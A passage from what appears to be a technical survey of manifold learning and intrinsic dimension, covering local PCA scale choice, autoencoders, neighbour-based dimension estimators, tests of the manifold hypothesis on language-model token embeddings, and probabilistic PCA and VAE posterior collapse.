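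Kernel PCA is still an eigenvector calculation, so its components are ranked and unique in the same way as those of ordinary PCA. Reconstruction is no longer simple, though, because many lists of feature values match no point in the original space. For example, no point has x₁² = 1, x₂² = 1 and x₁x₂ = 0.

### Local PCA and the choice of scale

A small enough piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so another approach is to run PCA separately on the neighbours of each point. The top directions in each neighbourhood estimate the tangent directions there. *Local tangent space alignment* then joins the neighbourhoods by searching for one set of coordinates for all the data that agrees with the local coordinates in every neighbourhood, once those are shifted, rotated and stretched.

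No single coordinate can do this on a closed circle, because a coordinate that increases steadily around the circle can't return to its starting value after a full turn. Yao, Su and colleagues (2023) also note in *Manifold Fitting* that few methods of this type have theoretical guarantees.

The main difficulty is choosing the size of the neighbourhood. Kaslovsky and Meyer (2011), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation*, analysed it with a simple local model. For a unit circle, moving a distance ℓ along the tangent line at a point makes the circle drop away from the line by about ℓ²/2. If the points in a neighbourhood have ℓ spread evenly between −r and r, then

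tangent variance from the circle = r²/3

false normal variance from curvature = r⁴/45

Noise adds 0.0025 in both directions. For three values of the half-width r, this gives:

| Half-width r | Tangent variance from the circle | False normal variance | Noise variance | Total tangent variance ÷ total normal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.000002 | 0.0025 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0014 | 0.0025 | 22 |
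| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.0222 | 0.0025 | 14 |

At r = 0.1, curvature is negligible but the noise is almost as large as the spread along the circle. With 200 points on the circle, only about six fall in the neighbourhood, and the estimated tangent is typically wrong by tens of degrees. At r = 0.5, the neighbourhood contains about 33 points and the typical error is around two degrees.

At r = 1, the neighbourhood covers half the circle. By the formula, curvature adds nine times as much normal variance as noise does, so someone reading the eigenvalues could mistake it for a second real dimension. The formula underestimates the variance from curvature at this radius, since the exact value for a circle is about 0.050. The ratio of tangent to normal variance is highest, about 23, at r ≈ 0.57, where noise and curvature contribute about equally to the normal variance.

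Kaslovsky and Meyer ran the same comparison on a noisy surface in three dimensions. Tangent planes estimated from small neighbourhoods were randomly oriented, and those estimated from large ones were tilted. Choosing the neighbourhood size separately at each point worked everywhere except in a small region where the surface bent very sharply.

For surfaces, *Principal Curvatures Estimation with Applications to Single Cell Data* (2025) uses the largest neighbourhood in which the top two directions still explain a chosen share of the variance. The user therefore chooses a share of variance instead of a neighbourhood size. The version for curves uses only the top direction. On the noisy circle, requiring 95% gives r ≈ 0.79, but requiring 99% gives no answer, because the top direction never explains more than about 96% of the variance at any size.

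Two other methods try to avoid the choice by using the structure of the whole data set:

- *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* (2025) calls the choice of neighbourhood size "often ill-posed". It keeps the neighbourhoods small and takes the tangent directions from functions that vary slowly over the whole data set.
- *Manifold Diffusion Geometry* (2024) estimates tangents from how a diffusion process would spread through the data, with no neighbourhood size to set. The paper reports that this is much less sensitive to noise and uneven sampling than local PCA.

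### When no scale works

A good neighbourhood must be large compared with the noise and small compared with the bends. Kaslovsky and Meyer's guarantee for local PCA requires, leaving constants aside, that the following quantity is positive for a unit circle:

r²/3 − r⁴/45 − cσ²

Here σ is the noise standard deviation and c = 1 + √(D − 1), where D is the ambient dimension, so c = 2 in the plane. In the example above, the expression is negative at r = 0.1 and positive at r = 0.5. Since r can't exceed 1 on a unit circle, no neighbourhood satisfies the condition if σ is above about 0.39.

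More ambient dimensions make this worse. If the same circle lies in a plane within a 784-dimensional space and every variable is noisy, c is about 29 and the limit falls to about 0.10. The circle's curvature is unchanged, but noise can push points off the circle in many more directions.

Kaslovsky and Meyer call the general version of this limit a geometric uncertainty principle. Roughly, the manifold must curve less than the surface of the ball that the noise fills around each point.

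A rippled circle shows what happens when structure and noise are the same size. Suppose a circle's radius rises and falls by 0.07 in 31 waves, each about 0.2 long. The ripple has a variance of about 0.0025, the same as the noise in the earlier example. Without noise, a neighbourhood much smaller than a wave follows the ripple, which is then part of the signal. A neighbourhood with r = 0.5 covers several waves, so the ripple adds to the normal variance just as random noise would. If we also add noise with standard deviation 0.05, no neighbourhood size is suitable for recovering the ripple. At r = 0.05, the variance along the tangent is about 0.0008, only a third of the noise variance, and larger neighbourhoods smooth the waves away.

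In curved data, the distinction between signal and noise depends on scale. A circle with 31 ripples is one-dimensional at both coarse and fine scales, but the ripples appear as rough edges at the coarse scale and as distinct waves at the fine one. The data alone don't determine which description to use.

Knowing the noise level helps a great deal. Yao and colleagues assume that the data are evenly spread over a smooth manifold of known intrinsic dimension d, with noise of known size σ. Their method recovers the manifold to within a constant times σ² log(1/σ), which is much smaller than σ when the noise is small. The number of samples it needs grows like 1/σ^(d+3). For a curve (d = 1), halving the noise cuts the error bound to about a third but requires 16 times as many samples.

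### Why a linear autoencoder finds the PCA subspace

In a *linear* autoencoder, the encoder multiplies an input x by a matrix W to produce the code, and the decoder multiplies the code by a matrix V to rebuild the input. For data with the average subtracted, the output is VWx.

If the code has k numbers, every output is a weighted sum of the k columns of V, so all the outputs lie in one flat k-dimensional subspace. As the derivation of PCA showed, the top k principal components span the subspace with the smallest error. A linear autoencoder with the lowest possible error therefore projects the data onto that subspace, provided the k-th eigenvalue is larger than the next one.

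A linear autoencoder doesn't recover the individual principal components. If A is any invertible k × k matrix, replacing the encoder W with AW and the decoder V with VA⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, so the code can be any invertible linear mixture of the principal components.

Adding a nonlinear function to the encoder alone doesn't help, because the decoder still produces outputs in a flat subspace. Girard and Iovleff cite a proof that a network with a single hidden layer can't do better than PCA at this task. An autoencoder also needs a nonlinear decoder, such as one that turns an angle z into the point (cos z, sin z).

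A continuous encoder with a one-number code can't give every point on the closed circle its own code, so it must merge some points or cover much of its range within a small gap on the circle. With a two-number code, it can copy the input, noise included. Limiting the size of the code is therefore not enough to separate the circle from the noise.

### Denoising and contractive autoencoders

A *denoising autoencoder* receives an input with extra noise and learns to output the version without the extra noise. Where the input could have come from several original points, the best output is their average. Leban (2025), in *Distributional Autoencoders Know the Score*, quotes a result by Alain and Bengio for very small added noise of variance s²:

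output − input ≈ s² × gradient of the log density of the data

The gradient, known as the *score*, points in the direction where the data density increases fastest. Near the circle, it points straight towards the circle, along the normal. It has no tangential component because the density is constant in the tangent direction. The network therefore learns to push points back to the circle without moving them around it.

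The network pushes points toward the circle more strongly as s, the size of the added noise, increases. It keeps a fraction 0.0025/(0.0025 + s²) of a point's original distance from the circle, which is 96% for s = 0.01, 50% for s = 0.05 and 20% for s = 0.1. The point's position along the circle stays almost unchanged in all three cases. The size of the added noise therefore plays the same role as the size of a neighbourhood in local PCA.

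For flat, normally distributed data, the best output keeps a fraction λ/(λ + s²) of the input's distance from the mean along each principal component, where λ is the variance of that component. This is a gradual version of PCA's cut-off, and like the cut-off, it can suppress a low-variance direction that matters. In the earlier example of two variables with a correlation of 0.99, when the added noise is s = 0.1, the output keeps 99.5% of their sum but only half of their difference.

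A *contractive autoencoder* adds no noise and instead penalises the size of the code's Jacobian, as in the experiments by Rifai and colleagues. A linear version shows how this separates the directions. Suppose the decoder uses the same weights as the encoder, since otherwise the network could shrink the code and enlarge it again to avoid the penalty. If the code has size w per unit of movement along a component, the output keeps a fraction w² of that movement, and training minimises

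λ(1 − w²)² + αw²

where α is the strength of the penalty. The best value of w² is 1 − α/(2λ) if λ is above α/2, and zero otherwise. With α = 0.01, the autoencoder keeps 99% of a component with variance 0.5 and completely suppresses one with variance 0.0025. On curved data, a nonlinear network can do this separately in each region, so it can keep the tangent direction and suppress the normal one even as both turn.

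### Distributional principal autoencoders

An ordinary autoencoder does not order the numbers in its code, and it outputs one typical point for each code. Shen and Meinshausen addressed both problems in *Distributional Principal Autoencoders* (2024). *Anchor PCA* (2026) describes their method as a nonlinear variant of PCA that reconstructs distributions instead of averages.

The decoder takes the code and some random numbers and outputs a random sample. Training rewards samples for being close to the real data points with that code and for differing from one another. The best decoder reproduces the whole distribution of the points that share a code. On the noisy circle, if the code records the angle, the decoder would produce samples scattered about the circle at that angle, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

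The best encoder groups points that are as close together as possible. The average squared distance between two random points is 0.005 if they have the same angle, about 1 if they have the same horizontal position, and about 2 if they have the same radius. The angle is therefore the best single number to record, although it jumps where the circle closes.

Training orders the code numbers by scoring the decoder with none of them, with the first, with the first two, and so on, and adding up the scores, so the first number must be as useful as possible alone. For normally distributed data, the encoder finds the same subspace as PCA. On 10,000 points from a round normal distribution in the plane, where PCA has no preferred direction, Leban's encoder roughly recorded the angle first and the radius second.

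At the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Leban presented a theorem about data that lie exactly on a K-dimensional manifold. Suppose the encoder represents the manifold best with K′ code numbers, where K′ can be larger than K. If an encoder is optimal both at that size and among all shorter codes, its remaining code numbers are independent of the data once the first K′ are known. These extra numbers may repeat earlier information or be random, but they add no information about the data.

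This gives a testable criterion, unlike looking for an elbow in a scree plot. After training with too many code numbers, we check whether each additional one adds information about the data. In experiments on seven simple synthetic data sets, a regression predicted the surplus code numbers from the others almost perfectly, with R² between 0.987 and 0.9997.

The theorem doesn't separate signal from noise. On the noisy circle, the radius varies independently of the angle, so a second code number carries information and the test would count two dimensions. Even without noise, a continuous encoder may need two numbers for the circle, because with one number it must give some different points the same code. The theorem also describes the best possible encoder, which training on a finite sample only approximates. The section on generative models covers variational autoencoders, which handle surplus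 code numbers differently.

### What each method keeps from PCA

| Method | Ranked components | Unique answer | Reconstruction | What sets the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Yes, by variance | Yes, unless eigenvalues are equal | Yes | Number of components |
| Principal curve | No, there is only one curve | No | Yes, the nearest point on the curve | Length limit or smoothing window |
| Principal sub-manifold | Only locally | Depends on the starting point | Yes, the nearest point on the surface | Neighbourhood size |
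| Kernel PCA | Yes, by variance of the features | Yes, unless eigenvalues are equal | Not directly | Kernel and its width |
| Local PCA | Only within each neighbourhood | Yes, for a fixed neighbourhood, unless eigenvalues are equal | Only within each neighbourhood | Neighbourhood size |
| Autoencoder | No | No, many codes give the same output | Yes | Code size, added noise or penalty |
| Distributional principal autoencoder | Yes | No, relabelling the codes changes nothing | Yes, as a distribution | Number of code numbers |

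## Measuring how many dimensions real data have

Users of local PCA must choose how many directions to keep, and users of an autoencoder must choose a code size. Often they have to guess. Statistical methods can estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between data points, mostly by counting neighbours. If the data lie along a line, doubling the search distance around a point doubles the number of neighbours. On a surface the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^d.

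### The two-nearest-neighbour method

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, one of the simplest of these methods. For each data point, TwoNN uses the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to its second nearest.

Suppose that the data are evenly spread in the small region around a point. Once we know r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. A ball whose radius is m times smaller has 1/m^d of the volume, so

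probability that r₂/r₁ is greater than m = 1/m^d

The density of the data cancels out, so it doesn't matter whether the region is crowded or sparse. The formula also implies that the natural logarithm of the ratio averages 1/d. With n points, the estimate is therefore

d ≈ n / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

Here is the calculation for five invented points:

| Point | r₁ | r₂ | r₂/r₁ | ln(r₂/r₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
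| A | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.50 | 0.405 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.588 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.60 | 0.956 |

The logarithms add up to 2.267, so the estimate is 5/2.267, or about 2.2. Five points are only enough for an illustration. For larger samples of n points, the random error is roughly 1/√n of the estimate, which is 10% for 100 points and 1% for 10,000.

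Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the ratios instead of adding up logarithms. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) note in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the two calculations agree for large samples. With 2,500 points, the line fit gave estimates of 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. For a 20-dimensional distribution with many extreme outliers, it gave 6.05. Dropping the largest 10% of the ratios raised that estimate to 22.16, and Facco and colleagues then did this routinely.

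An older method by Levina and Bickel uses the k nearest neighbours of each point. It averages ln(r_k/r_j) over the k − 1 neighbours closer than the k-th, instead of using only ln(r₂/r₁), and TwoNN is the case k = 2.

### Noise, sample size and scale

TwoNN measures dimension at the scale of the distance between neighbours, which shrinks as the sample grows. The flat ribbon from the first section is 10 units long and 0.1 wide. With 20 points, a point's nearest neighbour is typically 0.25 away, much further than the ribbon's width, so the estimate is close to 1. With 100,000 points, the nearest neighbour is typically less than 0.002 away, and the estimate is close to 2. *HomID* (2025), a set of test cases for dimension estimators, identifies uneven stretching like the ribbon's as an overlooked cause of errors.

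Noise raises the estimated dimension when neighbouring points are so close together that it noticeably changes the distances between them. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points over a flat square and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Random subsamples of about 1,000 points gave a dimension of 2, but the estimate rose as the subsamples grew. They therefore recommend plotting the estimate against the sample size and looking for a plateau. For 1,032 MNIST images of the digit 2, they found a plateau at 13.4 for subsamples of 300 to 500 images, and the full set gave a higher estimate.

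The plateau method assumes that directions with little variation are unimportant. Facco and colleagues defend this with the example of a large molecule, whose atoms can all move slightly in three directions, although only a few combined movements are large. They want to count only those "soft" directions. This aim is sensible, but the resulting dimension can't then be evidence that low-variance directions are noise. A plateau could leave out a direction like the gap between temperature and dew point, which predicted cloud height so well in Jolliffe's data.

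A shortage of data lowers the estimate when the true dimension is high. Suppose that 10,000 points are evenly spread in a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. For a ball around one point to have enough volume to contain one other point on average, its radius would have to be about 2.3, so most of the ball would be outside the cube. The formula assumes that the neighbours are evenly spread in a ball, which is false in this case. High-dimensional estimates are also sensitive to small errors, because the median ratio r₂/r₁ is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions but 1.007 in 100.

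Noise can make TwoNN overestimate the dimension of even a simple shape. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested it on 500 points from spheres of one to eight dimensions, with noise of scale 0.05 in a 32-dimensional space. The estimates were 2 to 18 times too high, with 18.7 for the one-dimensional case. This noise moves a point by about 0.05 × √32 = 0.28, while 500 points on a circle of radius 1 are typically about 0.006 from their nearest neighbours, so the noise determines which points are neighbours. The paper drew no conclusions from its other dimension estimates.

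Comparing more distant neighbours, such as the second and the fourth, reduces this problem. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a method, Gride, and found it more robust to noise than TwoNN. Gride also estimates the dimension at each scale instead of giving a single number.

### Image data sets

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), Pope, Zhu and colleagues applied Levina and Bickel's method to popular image collections. Depending on the number of neighbours used (3 to 20), they estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and 26 to 43 for ImageNet (photographs with 150,528 values each). They took these estimates as support for the manifold hypothesis.

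They also tested the method on images from a generator that turns 128 latent variables into a picture. They set all but a chosen number of the latent variables to zero, which puts an upper limit on the true dimension. For 10,000 images of one dog breed and 20 neighbours, the results were:

| Latent variables left free | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 27.9 |
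| 64 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 31.3 |

The estimates level off at about 30, so the method couldn't distinguish 64 free variables from 128. Some of the shortfall could be real, because the generator may barely respond to some of its latent variables. That can't explain the shortfall in another of the paper's experiments, which added random noise with 2,560 dimensions to real photographs from CIFAR-10. The noisy images must have at least 2,560 dimensions, but the method estimated between 136 and 197. The ImageNet data could therefore have far more dimensions than the estimated 43.

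Other methods gave different numbers for the same images:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levina and Bickel, 5 neighbours | 11 | 21 | 18 | 14 |
| GeoMLE, which corrects for curvature and uneven density | 25 | 96 | 93 | 21 |
| TwoNN | 15 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Distances along a network of neighbours | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

The methods disagree even about the order. TwoNN assigned more dimensions to handwritten digits than to photographs, which Pope and colleagues considered implausible.

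Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, estimated dimension with a generative model instead of counting neighbours. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images by estimating the score, which, as with the denoising autoencoder, points back towards the manifold along a normal direction. The scores around an image therefore reveal the normal directions. The remaining directions are tangent, and their number is the manifold's dimension. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the method found 66 dimensions for the MNIST digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and that the approach used by Pope and colleagues severely underestimates dimension.

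These numbers are still far below 784, so the later work supports the idea that images have fewer dimensions than pixels, but not the idea that a dozen numbers describe a handwritten digit.

Pope and colleagues' other main finding doesn't depend on the exact numbers. They trained networks to tell two dog breeds apart in generated images, and the networks needed more examples when more latent variables were free. Enlarging the images, which raises the ambient dimension but not the intrinsic one, made almost no difference to the number of examples needed.

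### Different classes can have different dimensions

A manifold, strictly defined, has the same dimension everywhere. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argued that a single dimension is implausible for images, because an image of an 8 should take more parameters to describe than an image of a 1. They proposed that image data lie on several separate manifolds, possibly of different dimensions.

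Brown and colleagues' test for separateness uses the fact that a continuous function can't tear a connected region into disconnected pieces. An image generator is a continuous function of its latent variables, so if the data are in separate pieces, it must also produce some images in the gaps. They compared one generator trained on all the images with a set of generators trained on one class each, using the same total computation. They scored the images with a standard quality measure for which lower is better.

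The separate generators improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Separate generators for random groups of images did worse than a single one on both data sets, so having more parameters doesn't explain the improvement. On SVHN, the differences were within the margin of error. On CIFAR-100, the separate generators did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having only 500 images per class.

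They then applied Levina and Bickel's method to each class. The estimates varied widely between classes in every data set except SVHN. To check that this wasn't random error, they repeated the estimates on random subsamples of each class, and the results varied much less than they had between classes. The diffusion-based results for the digits 1 and 9 also suggest that dimension differs between classes.

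A single dimension estimate for a mixture of classes can fail to describe any of them. Brown and colleagues generated two sets of dog pictures, one with up to 120 true dimensions and one with at most one. The method estimated 22 dimensions for the first set, 3 for the second, and 5 for the two combined. It averages the inverses of the local dimensions, and 2/(1/22 + 1/3) is about 5.3, so the combined estimate is much closer to the estimate for the simpler half of the data.

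The classes match the separate pieces of the data only roughly. Brown and colleagues suggest that 1s and 7s may belong to the same piece, and that the dimension may vary within a piece. In CIFAR-100, classes with higher estimated dimension were harder to classify, but the correlation was only about −0.26. Giving those classes more weight in training raised accuracy only from 61.38% to 61.77%.

### Dimension across the layers of a network

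Ansuini and colleagues used TwoNN in 2019 to estimate the dimension of the activations at each layer of image classifiers. The estimates rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. Later studies found similar curves in language models, and some researchers interpreted the rise and fall as stages in which the network forms abstractions.

Schulte and Rügamer proved that the true dimension can't rise. Almost every layer of a standard network is *Lipschitz*, which means that it can magnify the distance between two inputs by at most some fixed factor. Such a function can flatten a surface into a curve but can't spread a curve out into a surface. (Attention layers satisfy the condition only if their inputs are bounded.)

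To find out what the estimates were measuring, the researchers ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Activations moved further apart from layer to layer, and in the early layers the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratio towards 1. For example, if the distances to a point's two nearest neighbours grow from 1.0 and 1.1 to 2.0 and 2.1, the ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.05, and a set of such points would have an estimated dimension of about 20 instead of 10.

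The estimates also closely followed a measure of how evenly the variance is spread across the principal components. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest interpreting the curves as changes in how the variance is spread, not in the number of coordinates.

The theorem is about the limit of infinitely small distances, so the curves can still be meaningful. If a layer stretches the ribbon's width from 0.1 to 10, the ribbon's true dimension is two before and after, but a sample of 20 points would look one-dimensional before the layer and two-dimensional after it. The change is real and could matter to the next layer, which may be able to use a difference that was previously too small.

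### Tests that can reject a manifold

An estimator always produces a number, even if the data are not on a manifold at all. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan designed a test that can give a negative answer. The user specifies a dimension, a maximum volume, a minimum reach and an acceptable average squared distance from the data to the manifold. With high probability, the test then correctly reports one of two things:

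- Some manifold fits the data if we relax these limits by a constant factor.
- No manifold fits the data if we tighten the limits by a constant factor.

Both statements can be true in borderline cases. The test doesn't choose the dimension or show that the manifold's coordinates mean anything.

The number of samples the test needs doesn't depend on the ambient dimension but grows exponentially with the intrinsic one. Pope and colleagues note that sampling only the corners of a d-dimensional cube takes 2^d points. For d = 43, their highest estimate for ImageNet, that is about 9 trillion points, while ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.3 million images. The test is also impractical because the theory leaves some of the constants unspecified, as Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) point out in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*.

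Robinson and colleagues built a usable test of the manifold hypothesis and applied it to *token embeddings*, the vectors that a language model assigns to tokens before its first layer. For each token, they count how many other tokens lie within a distance r, and plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a manifold without sharp bends, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the dimension. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, for example, the slope is about 53. If the slope changes significantly, they reject the hypothesis for that token.

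Noise alone can change the slope. A thin, noisy sheet has many dimensions at distances smaller than its thickness and two at larger ones, so its slope falls as distance grows. Robinson and colleagues therefore also test a looser hypothesis, that the tokens lie on a kind of thickened manifold on which the slope may fall with distance but not rise. For example, the slope would rise around a point halfway up a flagpole in a field, because nearby there is only the one-dimensional pole, while further away there is also the two-dimensional ground.

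The tests rejected the manifold hypothesis for many tokens in all four models (GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B). They also rejected the looser hypothesis in every model except Pythia. In GPT-2, the irregular tokens can appear only at the start of a word. In Pythia, they were mostly meaningless word fragments.

These results don't rule out a manifold that bends very sharply near some tokens, because the test assumes a minimum reach. Schulte and Rügamer also note that a vocabulary is, strictly speaking, a finite set of points and so has dimension zero. The test checks whether the tokens are arranged like a sample from a smooth surface.

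A *stratified manifold* is a set of smooth pieces of different dimensions that meet, like a field with a flagpole. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, argued that token embeddings have this form. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025) describes a model whose 32,016 tokens lie in a 4,096-dimensional space, on pieces of at most 14 dimensions.

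We have a theoretical reason to expect the same of activations. Many researchers think that an activation is approximately a sum of a few concept vectors, each with a positive weight. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher et al., 2026) points out that activations would then lie on a stratified manifold. Activations that combine the same three concepts fill a three-dimensional piece. Where one of the weights reaches zero, this piece ends and meets the two-dimensional piece for the other two concepts.

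Near a boundary between pieces, a point's neighbours come from several pieces, which distorts local estimates. Mackey and colleagues showed this in a small network whose true structure they knew. Running PCA on neighbouring activations gave noisy tangent directions, but calculating how the activations respond to changes in the input recovered the directions almost perfectly.

### How many noisy variables can produce a manifold

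In the model of Whiteley and colleagues, which produces a manifold without assuming one, the value of variable j for data point i is

Yᵢⱼ = Xⱼ(Zᵢ) + σEᵢⱼ

In the car photographs from the first section, Zᵢ is the camera angle of photograph i, Xⱼ is a random function that describes how the brightness of pixel j varies with the angle, and σEᵢⱼ is noise.

The surface appears when there are many variables. We can compare two photographs by multiplying their brightness values pixel by pixel and averaging over all the pixels. The noise in one photograph is unrelated to the noise in the other, so its contribution averages out to nearly zero, and the result depends almost entirely on the two camera angles. PCA uses only these averages, so it places each photograph close to a position set by its angle, and those positions form a loop.

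In Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy's *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis*, the largest error among n data points with p variables shrinks in proportion to 1/√n + √(n/p). The guarantee therefore requires many data points and far more variables than data points. Two further results describe how closely the surface matches the latent variable:

- The surface has the same overall shape as the space of latent values if any two latent values differ in their effect on at least one variable. A plain round vase violates this condition, because it looks the same from every side and its loop would shrink to a point.
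- If the similarity between nearby photographs depends only on the difference in angle, then distances along the surface are proportional to differences in angle.

This explains why manifolds could be common, but not why they should be meaningful. A latent variable can be anything that affects many of the measurements, including lighting or sensor drift. A latent variable that affects only a few pixels, such as the position of a decimal point on a price tag, contributes almost nothing to an average over 110,592 pixels.

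### Spectra that decline without a gap

The model also explains why the car photographs needed 20 principal components for 91.5% of the variance when only the angle changed. A pixel's brightness can rise and fall several times during a full turn. PCA represents slow changes with one pair of components, changes that are twice as fast with another pair, and so on, as it did for the circle in the section on kernel PCA.

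With a Gaussian similarity, a latent circle needs 4 components to reach 91.5% of the variance if the width is 1, and 17 if the width is 0.2. At a smaller width, two photographs stop resembling each other sooner as the camera moves. The number of components therefore depends more on how quickly the pictures change than on how many things are changing.

A smoothly declining spectrum can also come from data that really have many dimensions. Suppose the data vary independently in thousands of directions, with a standard deviation of 1/k along the k-th direction. Then 10 directions have a standard deviation of at least 0.1, and 100 have one of at least 0.01. The spectrum has no natural cutoff, so the number of dimensions we count depends on the smallest difference we care about.

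The spectrum alone can't always separate these two cases, but neighbour distances can help. When there is little noise, the estimated dimension of the latent circle settles at 1 as samples are added, while that of the data with independent directions keeps rising. With noise, both estimates rise. Whiteley and colleagues' guarantee assumes that a fixed, finite number of components captures everything except noise, but they regard this as a mathematical convenience. In their simulations, keeping a moderate number of components could work well even when the true number was infinite, because each extra component recovers some structure but also adds noise.

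## How generative models rank their latent directions

A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data. Many generative models draw latent variables at random and use a network called a *decoder* or *generator* to turn them into an image or another kind of data. They usually draw each variable from a normal distribution with a variance of one. The variances are then equal, so any ranking of the variables has to come from what the decoder does with them.

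### Probabilistic PCA

The simplest model of this kind is *probabilistic PCA*, which Tipping and Bishop published in 1999. It assumes that each data point is

x = m + Wz + noise

Here m is the average data point, z is a list of independent latent variables with variance one, W is a matrix, and the noise has variance σ² in every direction.

Along a principal component, the model produces a variance of w² + σ², where w is how far the output moves when the corresponding latent variable increases by one. If the data have variance λ along that component, the best fit is w² = λ − σ². Since w² can't be negative, a component with variance below σ² gets w = 0, and its latent variable has no effect on the output.

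The *posterior variance* of a latent variable is the uncertainty that remains about it once we have seen the data point. The formulas in Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, give σ²/λ for a component that the model keeps. For a component that it drops, the posterior variance is 1, the same as before seeing the data. Here are the results for three components with variances of 4, 1.5 and 0.8:

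| Data variance λ | Posterior variance if σ² = 1 | Information in the latent variable | Posterior variance if σ² = 0.5 | Information in the latent variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 0.13 | 1.5 bits |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.29 bits | 0.33 | 0.79 bits |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 bits | 0.63 | 0.34 bits |

With σ² = 1, the component with variance 0.8 is treated as noise and its latent variable carries no information. With σ² = 0.5, the latent variables for all three components carry information. The data are the same in both cases, so the boundary between signal and noise is a modelling choice.

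When σ² is estimated from the data, the number of latent variables determines which components count as noise. The best estimate of σ² is the average variance of the components that have no latent variable. With two latent variables, the estimate is 0.8. With one, it is (1.5 + 0.8)/2 = 1.15, and the component with variance 1.5 counts as noise only because the model has no latent variable left for it.

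Checking whether an eigenvalue exceeds σ² is also a weak test when data are limited. With half as many variables as samples, pure noise of variance 1 produces eigenvalues of up to 2.91 (see the section on PCA). A model with σ² = 1 and enough latent variables would keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, even though all of them are noise.

### Variational autoencoders and posterior collapse

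A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) replaces the matrix W with a neural network. For each input, its encoder outputs an average a and a variance s² for each latent variable. The decoder then rebuilds the input from a random code with those averages and variances. Training minimises

squared error / (2σ²) + β × information cost

The KL term is the sum of ½(a² + s² − ln s² − 1) over the latent variables, where a and s² are the mean and variance of each variable's code. It is zero for a variable with a = 0 and s² = 1 whatever the input, because that variable is pure noise, and it grows as the code becomes more precise. The weight β on this term is 1 in an ordinary VAE and takes another value in a *β-VAE*.

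Using a latent variable lowers the total loss only if it reduces the error term by more than it increases the penalty term. Otherwise, the encoder learns to output a = 0 and s² = 1 for every input and the decoder ignores the variable, which is called *posterior collapse*.

Lucas and colleagues proved that the best linear VAE is identical to probabilistic PCA. A linear β-VAE keeps a component only if its variance exceeds βσ². With σ² = 0.5 and β = 4, the cut-off is 2, so the model would keep only the component with variance 4. Lucas and colleagues also showed that, for nonlinear VAEs with normally distributed noise, changing β is equivalent to changing σ² and the learning rate.

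Most earlier papers attributed posterior collapse to the KL term, and researchers tried to prevent it by weakening that term. Lucas and colleagues found that, in a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder, the KL term adds no new places for training to get stuck. The same collapsed solutions already exist in probabilistic PCA when σ² is too large.

They then trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 latent variables on MNIST, and counted a latent variable as collapsed if its information cost was below 0.01 for at least 99% of the images. They either fixed σ² or let training adjust it:

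| Initial σ² | Collapsed if σ² stays fixed | Final σ² if training adjusts it | Collapsed if training adjusts σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.32 | 74% |
| 1 | 27% | 1.18 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1.19 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 1.19 | 23% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 1.21 | 27% |

With σ² fixed, the results followed the linear theory. When training adjusted σ², the last four runs ended with almost the same noise level, but the share of latent variables that collapsed ranged from 23% to 48%. The number that do not collapse therefore depends on both the starting point and the data. On photographs of faces, the pattern was less regular even with σ² fixed, with 2.5% of latent variables collapsed at σ² = 1 and 33% at σ² = 0.1.

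### Ranking latent variables by the decoder's Jacobian

In a nonlinear decoder, the effect of a latent variable can vary across the latent space. Each column of the decoder's Jacobian gives the output's rate of change with respect to one latent variable at a given point.

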